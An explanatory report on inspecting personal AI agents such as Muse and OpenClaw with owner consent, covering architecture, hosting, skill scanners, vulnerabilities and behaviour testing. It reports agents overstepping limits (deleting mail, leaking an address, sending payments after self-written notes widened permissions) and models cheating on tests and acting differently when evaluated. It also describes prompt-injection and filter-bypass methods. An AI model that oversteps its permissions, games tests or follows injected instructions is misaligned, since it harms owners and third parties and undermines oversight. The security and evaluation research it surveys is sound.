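# Inspecting Personal AI Agents When the Owner Must Consent

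## What a personal AI agent is made of, and who holds each part

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, using that person's accounts, files and money. It runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot, but a chatbot produces text and waits for the next message, while an agent can also act. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of a message from a colleague. A chatbot can help draft the reply, but an agent can in principle receive the message, work out an answer and send it. Here, the owner is the person the agent acts for and who controls its settings, whether or not they own the computer it runs on. The provider is the company or project that supplies the model, the agent software or the hosting.

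*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), distinguishes personal agents from those used inside companies and public administrations, because personal agents work in consumer apps such as calendars, travel planners and finance tools. To be useful, they may need login details, financial records, health information and years of messages.

The best public user numbers are for Muse, the agent Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on 21 October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. That makes roughly 2.5 million daily users. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3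 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal Meta data from a few weeks earlier, reported that over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in any way. Far more people have set up an agent than use one regularly, and a neglected agent may still have access to its owner's mailbox.

Nobody has a comparable figure for OpenClaw, the best-known open-source agent. Its GitHub page had more than 360,000 stars by May 2026, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), but starring a page only bookmarks it, so stars don't count installations. Network scans find only installations their owners have left exposed to the internet.

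The parts of a personal AI agent, and who holds them, determine what a regulator can examine to find out whether the agent is safe and whose permission the regulator needs.

### The parts

Pirch and colleagues surveyed the open-source agents and derived a common architecture from them. They use the programmer Simon Willison's definition, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal," where LLM stands for large language model. The harness is the software that runs the loop. It gives the model its tools, memory and permissions, and carries out the model's actions.

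Their running example is a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. When the message arrives, the harness collects the recent conversation, relevant memories (such as where the owner lives) and descriptions of the available tools. It joins these into one long prompt and passes it to the model. The model returns a next step, such as a call to a weather service. The harness makes the call, adds the result to the prompt and passes the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit. A timer can also start the loop, so the agent may work while its owner sleeps.

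So the harness, never the model, accesses the mailbox or the bank account. The same model can be fairly harmless in a strict harness and dangerous in a loose one, so testing the model alone doesn't show whether the agent is dangerous.

A skill is an add-on of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability. Most skills describe how to reach a goal and leave the model to choose the tool calls at run time. As Pirch and colleagues point out, the same skill can therefore lead to different actions depending on the surrounding text, the model and the task. Skills can also bring in third-party programs. Marketplaces offer over a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. OpenClaw-style agents can install skills or rewrite their own code, so the software on a machine may change without the owner doing anything.

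Memory usually consists of ordinary text files, with lasting facts in one place and daily notes in another. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the harness condenses it. An error or a planted instruction can survive this step and affect what the agent does weeks later. Credentials are the passwords and access keys for the owner's accounts. Permissions set what the agent may do with those accounts and when it must ask first.

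Some agents keep part of their safety rules as plain sentences in the same text files that hold the agent's name and manner of speaking. These sentences only influence the model, and later text can override them. Permissions that the harness enforces in code offer stronger protection, but Pirch and colleagues found a weakness in how all four agents they tested (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) enforce them. The check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who gains control of that code is well placed to bypass the check.

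Logs record the messages, the tool calls and their results, and often the model's intermediate reasoning. They are the closest thing to a history of what the agent did, but an inspector cannot assume they will be available. Using operating-system logging as the standard, Pirch and colleagues rated three of the four agents as having no logging and NemoClaw as having partial logging.

### Three ways to host an agent

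In the first arrangement, a company runs everything and the owner reaches the agent through an app. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse runs on a virtual machine, a software-made computer inside a larger one, in Meta's own cloud. OpenAI's Dots, which appeared three weeks later, work similarly. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, runs on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The owner can inspect the Dot's computer and can also give the Dot access to a laptop at home, which lets the agent reach files that OpenAI does not store.

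OpenClaw is an example of the second arrangement. The harness, memory and passwords are on a machine the owner controls, while the model typically runs on a company's servers. At every turn of the loop, that company receives the prompt, including any memory and correspondence the harness has put into it. The company never holds the memory files themselves, but over months of use it could see much of their contents.

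In the third arrangement, the model also runs on the owner's machine. Meta has released a small model, Muse Glimmer, that anyone may download and run. The Irish Times' *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI* (2026) says it needs about 24 to 32 gigabytes of available memory, more than the columnist's laptop had. Documents can then stay offline, although an attacker who takes over the agent can still get at them. For people who already run an OpenClaw-style agent, the chipmaker NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which runs the agent in a restricted environment and can direct all its requests to a local model. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Runtime Ensures Model Inference Never Leaves the Operator’s Private Network?* (2026) claims that with every layer switched on, no request can reach an outside model, even after a configuration mistake. NVIDIA is describing its own product, and the claim covers only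 requests to the model. An email that the agent sends still passes through a mail company.

| Part | Hosted by a company (Muse, Dots) | Own machine, remote model (OpenClaw) | Everything on the owner's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider | Model provider | Owner |
| Harness | Provider | Owner | Owner |
| Skills | Provider's cloud | Owner, often from a public marketplace | Owner, often from a public marketplace |
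| Memory | Provider's cloud | Owner; extracts go to the model provider | Owner |
| Credentials | Provider's cloud | Owner | Owner |
| Permissions | Owner sets them; provider's software enforces them | Owner | Owner |
| Logs | Provider's cloud; Muse shows the owner an audit trail | Owner; the model provider receives the prompts | Owner |
| Who could open it without asking the owner | Provider, for every part | Model provider, for the model and the contents of prompts | Nobody, short of getting into the machine |

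The last row covers what is technically possible, regardless of what the law allows. Meta's policies forbid its staff to look inside Muse users' machines, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reported that David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering, told Wired the company technically could. An inspector with legal power over Meta could therefore seek access through the company rather than the owner, whereas access to a fully local agent has to come through the owner.

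The agents that only their owners can open are also the ones with the least central control. Pirch and colleagues judge that OpenClaw-style agents offer attackers a broader and less centrally governed target than any other publicly available kind of agent. They count over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. The count does not prove that OpenClaw is worse built than Muse, because open code attracts more people looking for flaws, but it does mean that a good deal can go wrong on machines no provider can check.

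### Muse as Meta described it at launch

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) is the fullest public account of a hosted agent. Tarek Sheasha is a vice president at Meta's AI division, so this is Meta's description of its own design, as of September 2026.

Every user gets a separate Linux virtual machine with a browser and enough storage and computing power for real work. Meta divides the machine into two zones. One is an isolated cell containing the harness, the owner's working files and every program Muse runs. Untrusted material such as web pages and emails enters the cell, and some of it may contain prompt injection, which is hidden instructions meant to take over the agent. Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. The cell's administrator account is therefore treated as an unprivileged user outside it. The cell has its own file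 system and lacks the system privileges to trace other programs or reconfigure the network.

The protective services run outside the cell, where the agent should be unable to alter them. One uses separate models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other dangers. Another stores the owner's credentials. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that Muse can use a password without seeing it, and that purchases can go through a single-use card number.

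The third is a gatekeeper called Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel checks each outgoing action against current policies and prompts the owner when none covers it, according to SiliconANGLE. It also distinguishes read access from write access, as The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* noted, so an owner can let Muse read mail but not send it.

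Suppose an owner asks Muse to cancel a gym membership by email. The harness builds the prompt in its cell. The classifiers check the prompt on its way to the model and the model's answer on its way back. The answer contains a request to send the email. That request goes to Sentinel, and Muse asks the owner before the email is sent.

Some data leaves the machine. Sheasha describes the virtual machine as the system of record and says that Muse sends out "limited data" for inference (running the model) and telemetry (measuring how the system performs). Whatever data a task requires also goes to outside services through Sentinel. Owners can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, which implies that Meta may use those interactions if owners don't opt out. Meta said at launch that Muse does not share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems. Six weeks later, Zuckerberg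 told investors that people who want Muse to improve their content and ads across Meta's apps will be able to connect it to those apps. Meta has promised a confidential version of the virtual machine, encrypted with a key that only the owner holds.

There is a little outside evidence on how accurate the description is. In *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) reports telling Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to Google Drive. Muse did so, and the archive was 6.8 gigabytes unpacked. It included scripts that use the Linux tool Sheasha names to start an isolated cell. James cautions that the files were not enough to audit the whole service, and an archive made inside the cell can hardly show how well Sentinel or the classifiers work. The episode suggests that an owner can hand over a copy of a hosted agent's files without the provider's help. But Muse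 packed the archive itself, so an inspector who relied on it would be trusting the agent under examination to leave nothing out.

### The conflict over consent

Consent-gated inspection means examining an agent's software, settings, memory or logs only if the owner agrees. James's findings show why the owner should be asked first. The archive held a short sheet of facts, preferences and commitments, dated files of daily notes, and records of 113 subagents (helper agents that Muse starts for parts of a task) with traces of their work. The roughly 68 skills included ones for health services, shopping and home devices.

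An agent's files are the best evidence for someone investigating a failure. TechSpot reports that a Muse agent gave its user's home address, without permission, to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and invited the stranger over. To find out why, an investigator would want to know what the agent had read, what it had stored about the address and which permission allowed it to send the message. The same files also amount to an unintended diary of the owner's life. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that an agent with access to many accounts can infer things its owner never disclosed, such as cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status. The files also contain information about other people, who have no say when the owner lets an inspector in. Meta, for example, advertises that Muse remembers the dietary restrictions of an owner's friends.

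However, agents also act on people who never agreed to the risk. In February 2026, a Meta security researcher's OpenClaw deleted emails from her inbox after she had told it to suggest deletions and wait. The loss was hers, and she had arguably accepted that risk, but a stranger whom an agent deceives has not. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive and target real people. Because these were tests, the rate is a poor guide to how often a Muse that orders groceries would do the same. But the tests do show that the person harmed may be unable to control the agent's settings or open its logs.

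The conflict is sharper for the memory and the logs than for the model, the harness and the standard skills, which are the same for very many owners and reveal almost nothing about any of them. An inspector could learn a lot from these shared parts without reading anyone's mail. But the model selects its actions based on the text it is given, so identical software can behave differently for two owners because their memory and logs differ. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that the right infrastructure can improve both safety and privacy, with encryption and related techniques supporting strong safeguards while human access stops being routine. Tetali also lists incidents, when an investigator most wants to read the record, among the unsolved challenges.

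Three methods may provide evidence about an agent with less reading of private files. Certification is the approval of a type of agent before its sale or release, based on tests of a sample. Periodic checks repeatedly examine an individual agent already in use, as a garage inspects a car every year or two. In remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a statement of which software the computer has loaded, and someone elsewhere can check that statement without opening the owner's files.

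## Deciding what an inspection has to establish

No method can directly test the claim "this agent is safe", so an inspector has to replace it with narrower claims that evidence can confirm or refute. Six claims cover most of what a regulator would want to know about a personal agent: which model and software version it runs, whether it has the fixes for known flaws, which skills it has, what it is allowed to do without asking, how it behaves in tests, and what it has done so far.

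The table below lists checks for an agent on the owner's own machine, with the least intrusive first. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Claim | What the inspector must see | Private material exposed | How long the answer stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs this model and this software version | Version number, fingerprints of the program files, model setting | Almost none | Until the next update or change of model |
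| It has the fixes for known flaws | The same, plus network and sandbox settings, to compare with published advisories | Almost none, apart from details of the home network | Until someone reports the next flaw |
| It has these skills and no others | The skill folder, including the text and code of each skill | The owner's interests, sometimes including health or money | Until the owner or the agent adds or edits a skill |
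| It may do only these things without asking | Permission settings, approval rules, connected accounts, and any standing instructions in memory | Which banks and services the owner uses; much more if the inspector reads memory | Until a setting changes or the agent writes a new note |
| It behaves safely in tests | Its actions in staged tasks, over many runs | Nothing from a blank copy; potentially anything in memory from the owner's own agent | Only while the model, skills and memory stay as they were |
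| It has done no harm so far | Logs, session history, sent mail, payment records | Letters, purchases, other people's data, possibly passwords | For good, but only for the period the records cover |

A test on a blank copy, with an empty memory and an invented mailbox, exposes none of the owner's data and could move to the top of the table, but nobody uses a blank copy. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, reports that the agent keeps updating its own memory, identity and skill files. Because of these updates, two owners who start from the same release will soon have different agents.

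### Versions and known flaws

The first claim must be checked separately for the software and the model, because OpenClaw lets an owner swap the model without changing the rest of the software. Fingerprints can show whether the claim is true of the software. If the owner rents the model, the settings file gives only the provider's product name for it, and only the provider can confirm which model runs under that name.

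To check for fixes, an inspector compares the version with the published security advisories, which are notices describing flaws. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or about six a day. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more came between March and mid-April. The total is far higher than the 100 or so catalogued vulnerabilities that Pirch and colleagues counted, probably because many advisories are never entered in the public catalogues.

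Over half of the advisories concern two components. The gateway, which links all the other parts and decides which connections to trust, accounts for 121, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. The code that receives messages from apps such as Telegram and Slack accounts for 119. The filter that decides which commands the agent may run has 77, the code that passes the model's requests to tools has 69, and the sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain the agent's commands) has 39. Only 28 concern the distribution of skills and plug-ins.

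Like the smaller count, these figures partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws, but they also show that an up-to-date agent doesn't stay up to date for long. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, each rated only moderate or high, that together let an attacker run programs on the host machine without logging in. So an inspection that required fixes only for critical flaws would pass an agent with all three.

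Some weaknesses are in the settings, and no update removes them. OpenClaw itself never enforced its sandbox's isolation, so the sandbox's strength depends on how the owner configured the underlying container software. The second row of the table therefore includes settings as well as a version number.

### Skills and the scanners that judge them

It is easy to list an agent's skills but much harder to decide whether they are acceptable, and there are too many to read them all by hand. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills, which grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. Of the skills they could read, 85% contained text that matched at least one sign of privileged access, most often running shell commands or using the network. These matches are not evidence of malice, since a useful skill usually needs some access. But 78%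 of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, so there was little sign that anyone had looked at them.

The registry shows results from three automated scanners: one that uses a language model, one that applies fixed rules to the text and code, and VirusTotal. All three gave a usable verdict on 61,990 skills and disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but only 446 were flagged by all three.

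Disagreement among the scanners doesn't show which one is right, so Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers judge a sample of 180 skills. The sample came from the 276 skills in the registry whose current files exactly matched an archived copy, and it included 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Both reviewers labelled all 180 separately, without seeing the scanners' output, and then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a lower bar than calling it malicious. The percentages below are weighted to represent the 276 skills.

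| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags that reviewers upheld | Share of acceptable skills it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

The reviewers found cause for concern in 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The 276 skills are a small and unusual group, because most of the registry couldn't be matched to the archive, so the rates may not hold for ClawHub as a whole. Still, the rates are poor enough that a clean scan should be treated as weak evidence that a skill is safe.

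The pass mark greatly affects how many agents fail. If one flag from any scanner is enough to fail an agent, an agent with five randomly chosen skills would fail about nine times in ten. If all three scanners must flag the same skill, fewer than 1% of skills would cause a failure, and most of the concerning ones would get through.

An inspector can at least use fingerprints to check that a skill matches its published version. This check requires a trustworthy reference copy, but the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline between March and June 2026, during the study.

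### What the agent may do without asking

Permissions vary from owner to owner, so an inspector can't check them once for everyone. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. Their concerns clustered around conditions they had set themselves, including what the agent could access, what it recorded and when it had to ask.

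The settings show what an owner meant to allow, but the agent may be able to do more. OpenClaw's command filter checks the text of each command against an approved list, and attackers have found many ways to write a forbidden command so that the filter doesn't recognise it, such as splitting it across lines or abbreviating an option. Suwansathit and colleagues trace many separate bypasses to this one design choice.

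Commercial products have had the same problem. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report two authorised attacks that their team at IBM carried out in 2025. One target was a coding assistant that was allowed to run only a short list of supposedly harmless commands. Two of these, a file finder and a text editor, have little-known features that start other programs, which let the testers run whatever they liked.

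Human approval also failed, because the assistant read the raw text of a bug report while the person approving the work saw a formatted version that hid part of the text. The testers put their instructions in the hidden part. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval is not a reliable security boundary. The test used a coding assistant, but an email to an agent that answers mail can hide text in much the same way. An inspector who finds "ask before sending" switched on therefore knows that the owner will see a prompt, but not that the owner will understand what they are approving.

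### Testing the whole agent

Each check so far covers one part of the agent. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agents with a method adapted from fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many altered inputs to find failures. The VeriGrey tool plants an instruction in something the agent will read and records the sequence of tools the agent calls. It keeps the versions of the instruction that produce a new sequence and has a language model rewrite them so that the attacker's task looks like a necessary step in the owner's task.

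For OpenClaw, the researchers started with 74 skills that scanners had flagged as malicious or as possible prompt injection, and chose ten whose bad behaviour would be visible in the agent's actions. They ran each with three models. Only one of the ten worked in its original wording, whichever model the agent used. VeriGrey then had up to 20 runs per skill to find a version that worked. It succeeded with all ten skills on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2.

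One of the skills was supposedly for summarising YouTube videos. With the skill's original text, the agent asked permission for every action and never ran the malicious command. After VeriGrey added a sentence saying that no manual intervention was needed, the agent's output identified the skill as a likely attack, but the agent ran the command anyway.

The experiment shows that a verdict on a skill's text is a poor guide to what an agent will do with it. Scanners had already flagged all ten original skills as dangerous, but the agent resisted nine of them. Modest rewording then made nearly all ten work. Newer models have since replaced the three in the study, so the exact counts have probably changed.

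Zhang and colleagues also compared VeriGrey with a simpler tool that rewrote its attacks without looking at the agent's tool calls. They tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, giving each up to 100 runs per task against the same agent, which ran on GPT-4.1. In the mail and calendar setting, the simpler tool got the agent to carry out 16% of the planted tasks at least once, and VeriGrey got it to carry out 48%. In banking, the figures were 35% and 68%. An inspector using the simpler tool would have found a third as many failures in the mail and calendar setting, and the agent would have looked safer than it was.

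### Why behaviour tests are the weakest link

Of the six claims, the one about behaviour is closest to what a regulator cares about. A pass on that claim is also the hardest to trust, even with a good testing tool.

The same agent can do different things on the same task. *AgentLens* (2026) describes running one coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still had a standard deviation of under one point on a 100-point scale, so an average can be stable even when results on many individual tasks are not. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used.

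Scores can vary much more between runs on longer tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test using real office software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes 53.9% of the variance in scores to repeated runs of the same set-up, more than it attributes to differences between set-ups. All of these works measured task completion. Safety failures could vary more or less than that, but an inspector can't assume that one run is enough.

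Suppose an agent pays a bill without asking in 5% of runs of a certain test. An inspector who does 20 runs has about a 36% chance of never seeing the fault (0.95 to the power of 20). For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the inspector needs 59 runs, or 299 if the fault appears in only 1% of runs. These figures are for one scenario and assume the runs are independent.

Memory is a bigger problem, because it can change the agent's behaviour. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents do trivial coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task, where checking first would have revealed a reason to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of episodes without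 a note, but with one the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. In one example, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

No attacker was involved, and the user had said nothing unreasonable. The tasks were simulations in which acting immediately was always a mistake, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often this happens at home. But they show that an agent with an empty memory can pass a test, then fail most of it after one harmless conversation.

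Liang and colleagues had 599 memory notes rated for how much permission they gave, and 93% gave broader permission than the user had stated. Yet the ratings did not consistently predict which agents would act unsafely. An inspector who reads these notes may therefore invade the owner's privacy and still not know how the agent will behave.

Tests are more informative when the agent's memory is in place. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave the same requests to agents with read-only copies of their memory from different points in time, and to an agent with no memory. Violations became more common as ordinary memories accumulated, in both office assistants and OpenClaw-style agents. For the OpenClaw-style agents, the researchers planted fake credentials and searched for them in the agent's replies, files and tool-call log. An inspector could use this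 method too, because a program can search for a planted password without anyone reading the rest of that material.

The model may also know it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that current models often suspect this. The effect on their behaviour is hard to predict. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect explanations.

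A small experiment suggests that tests can also make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. An inspector could correct for the error if tests made every model look worse by a known amount, but the error can go either way.

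Owners who choose other models can face the same problem. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within months. The Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 was among the three most popular for OpenClaw in the hosting statistics that Zhang and colleagues used.

### An example: mail, a payment card and a closed memory

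Suppose an owner runs OpenClaw on a home computer, with a model rented from a company. The agent can read and send mail and pay by card. The owner has told it to ask before spending more than $50, and has agreed to an inspection provided that nobody reads the memory files.

The inspector can easily check the software version and the fixes. A small program on the owner's computer can report the version, the fingerprints, the model setting and the few network and sandbox settings that matter. But the model company would have to confirm which model it actually serves.

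The inspector can also get the skill list without opening the memory. The inspector can compare published skills with reference copies, but has to read any that the owner or the agent wrote, and these may contain private details. This produces a reliable inventory, but given how the scanners performed, the inspector can't reliably judge that every listed skill is harmless.

An inspection can establish only some of the agent's permissions. The inspector can see whether the agent may send mail and whether the harness enforces the $50 rule in code. If the rule is just a sentence in a memory file, the inspector can't see it or any later instruction to stop asking. A spending limit that the card company enforces would be better evidence, because it applies regardless of what the agent has written in its memory files.

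To check behaviour, the inspector could test a copy of the agent with no memory, but this would show how the release behaves and not much about this owner's agent. It would be better to run the tests on the owner's computer, using a read-only copy of the memory, a fake mailbox and a fake payment service, and send the inspector only the results. The inspector would not read the memory, although the model company would receive any parts of it that the harness put into the prompts. The owner would also have to pay for the model to run each scenario dozens of times.

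Claims about the agent's history are the hardest to settle on these terms. Keeping the memory closed doesn't help much, since the logs and sent mail are just as private, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues treat the tool-call log as one of the places where passwords can leak. The inspector could ask a narrower question, such as whether the agent ever spent more than $50 without approval. A card statement and a record of approvals would answer that, though the statement would also show the owner's purchases. But the approvals have to be recorded, and Pirch and colleagues rated several agents, including OpenClaw, as having no logging.

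## What can be learned about agents without inspecting them

Evidence gathered without inspecting an agent, such as network scans, service logs and incident reports, can show that the agent exists and sometimes that it has caused harm. It rarely shows who owns the agent or why it acted as it did.

Several of these ideas go back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors. The paper examines three ways to learn where agents operate and what they do: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It covers agents that individuals run themselves as well as those hosted by large companies, and discusses how these measures could affect privacy and the concentration of power.

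| Signal | What it can show | What it misses | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-wide scan | Installations with a control panel anyone can reach, sometimes with the version | Agents behind a firewall or tunnel; hosted agents such as Muse | Nobody |
| Model provider's logs | What the agent read and which actions the model chose | Agents with a local model; whatever went to other providers | The provider |
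| Website's logs | What a visitor did on that site | Whether the visitor was an agent or its owner | The website |
| Decoy system | What visitors try to do to an easy target | Agents with no reason to visit | Nobody except whoever runs the decoy |
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted and whom to contact | Agents with no identifier or a stolen one | The owner or provider, who must attach it |
| Incident report | Harm that someone noticed and traced to an agent | Harm that nobody noticed or traced | The person who reports it |

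The last column covers practical cooperation only. The law may also require the owner's consent, especially for logs that contain private messages.

### Scanning the internet for OpenClaw

OpenClaw owners can talk to their agents through a web-based control panel. According to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by Censys, a company that scans the public internet, the software by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and the project advises anyone who wants remote access to use an encrypted tunnel. Some owners put the panel on the open internet instead. Censys searched its records for pages with the panel's title and found 21,639 on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.

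The scanner requests a page much as a browser would, so the owner doesn't have to do anything and probably never notices. Most of the panels Censys found required an access token, which works like a password. So the scan showed that an agent was there, but not that a stranger could take control of it.

Other counts soon followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* reported successive results from the security-rating company SecurityScorecard. Claw Times reported a search of Censys data that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran during a press interview. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes a separate search of Censys data. The newest figure comes from *Companies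 are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, Sabin's (2026) October report on Censys's annual survey.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What the search counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with either of two panel titles | Censys |
| February | 40,214 | Installations, on 28,663 network addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| By 12 February | Over 135,000 | Installations | Constantinescu |
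| Late March | Almost 500,000 | "Instances" in a live search | Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Software identified as OpenClaw on four ports | CyberDesserts |
| July | Over 54,000 | Control panels | Sabin |

Part of the early rise was real, because people were installing OpenClaw very quickly, but the searches also counted different things. The January search looked for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", which came from two earlier names of the software. Rao, in *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care*, found that 22% of a slightly later set of panels had the newest title, "OpenClaw Control", which that search would have missed. The search on 31 March looked for OpenClaw's default port (a numbered channel for network traffic) and three neighbouring ones, so it would have missed any installation whose owner had chosen another port.

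Counts of OpenClaw installations depend on the period and on the unit, since one address can host several installations. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, but a count over two weeks can include machines that were online for only an afternoon. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) corrected its count of industrial control devices by removing likely fakes, and OpenClaw counts could also include decoys.

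CyberDesserts interprets the difference between 135,000 and 63,070 as a 53% fall in six weeks and credits owners who reacted to security warnings. This may be partly right, but it compares one company's count with another's. Such comparisons can be very unreliable. Maor's figure came from Censys data within about a week of the 63,070 and was nearly eight times as high. The number of installations can't plausibly have changed that much, so the search terms probably differed. The July figure suggests that exposure has at least stopped growing, if Censys used a similar search.

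The share of vulnerable installations is just as uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine quoted 63%. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported that 12,812 of the 40,214 exposed installations (32%) were open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the machine. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, from a slightly different date. The 63% figure probably includes less serious flaws. For an inspector, about a third is the more useful estimate of the share of exposed installations an attacker could have taken over in early February, but it is now ten months old.

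Scanners generally infer vulnerability from the version number instead of trying the attack, and this can work well at scale. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reported that Censys could read the version on 89% of exposed servers running n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and that 76% of those ran a version with a critical flaw. Repeating such a scan also shows how quickly people install fixes. OpenClaw's version, however, may have become harder to read. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists a flaw that disclosed OpenClaw's version and agent identifiers to outsiders until the release of 31 March. The fix protects owners from attackers, but it probably also keeps this information from regulators.

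These counts miss agents without an exposed panel, which include every installation that keeps the default setting, those behind a tunnel, and all hosted agents. Censys noted that many owners reportedly used tunnels from the network company Cloudflare, and that nobody had published a figure for them. Closing the port removes an agent from the count, but CyberDesserts points out that it doesn't change what the agent may do, and that an agent nobody can reach from outside can still read a malicious email or install a malicious skill.

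A scan can help a regulator find particular machines whose owners need a warning, but it can't provide the total number of agents or a fair sample of them. About half of the installations in the March count were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A hosting company can pass on a warning without telling the regulator who the customer is, though a regulator outside China may have little influence over those three. The owner would still have to install the fix, because OpenClaw has no central way to update or switch off every copy.

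### Records kept by model providers and websites

The provider of a rented model receives every prompt, so its logs can show an agent's actions and their results step by step. The provider could also search all its customers' logs at once for the wording of a known malicious skill, which inspecting individual machines could not match.

The provider's logs are the most informative outside source of information about an agent, and also the most intrusive. A regulator who gets them from the provider does not have to persuade each owner, but this hardly protects the owner's privacy better than inspecting the agent would.

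The logs also have gaps. A local model leaves no record with any provider, and when an owner uses several providers, each has only part of the record. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the operator of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that attacked a software developer in a blog post in February 2026, rotated between several models from different providers. An investigator would have had to identify those providers and combine their records.

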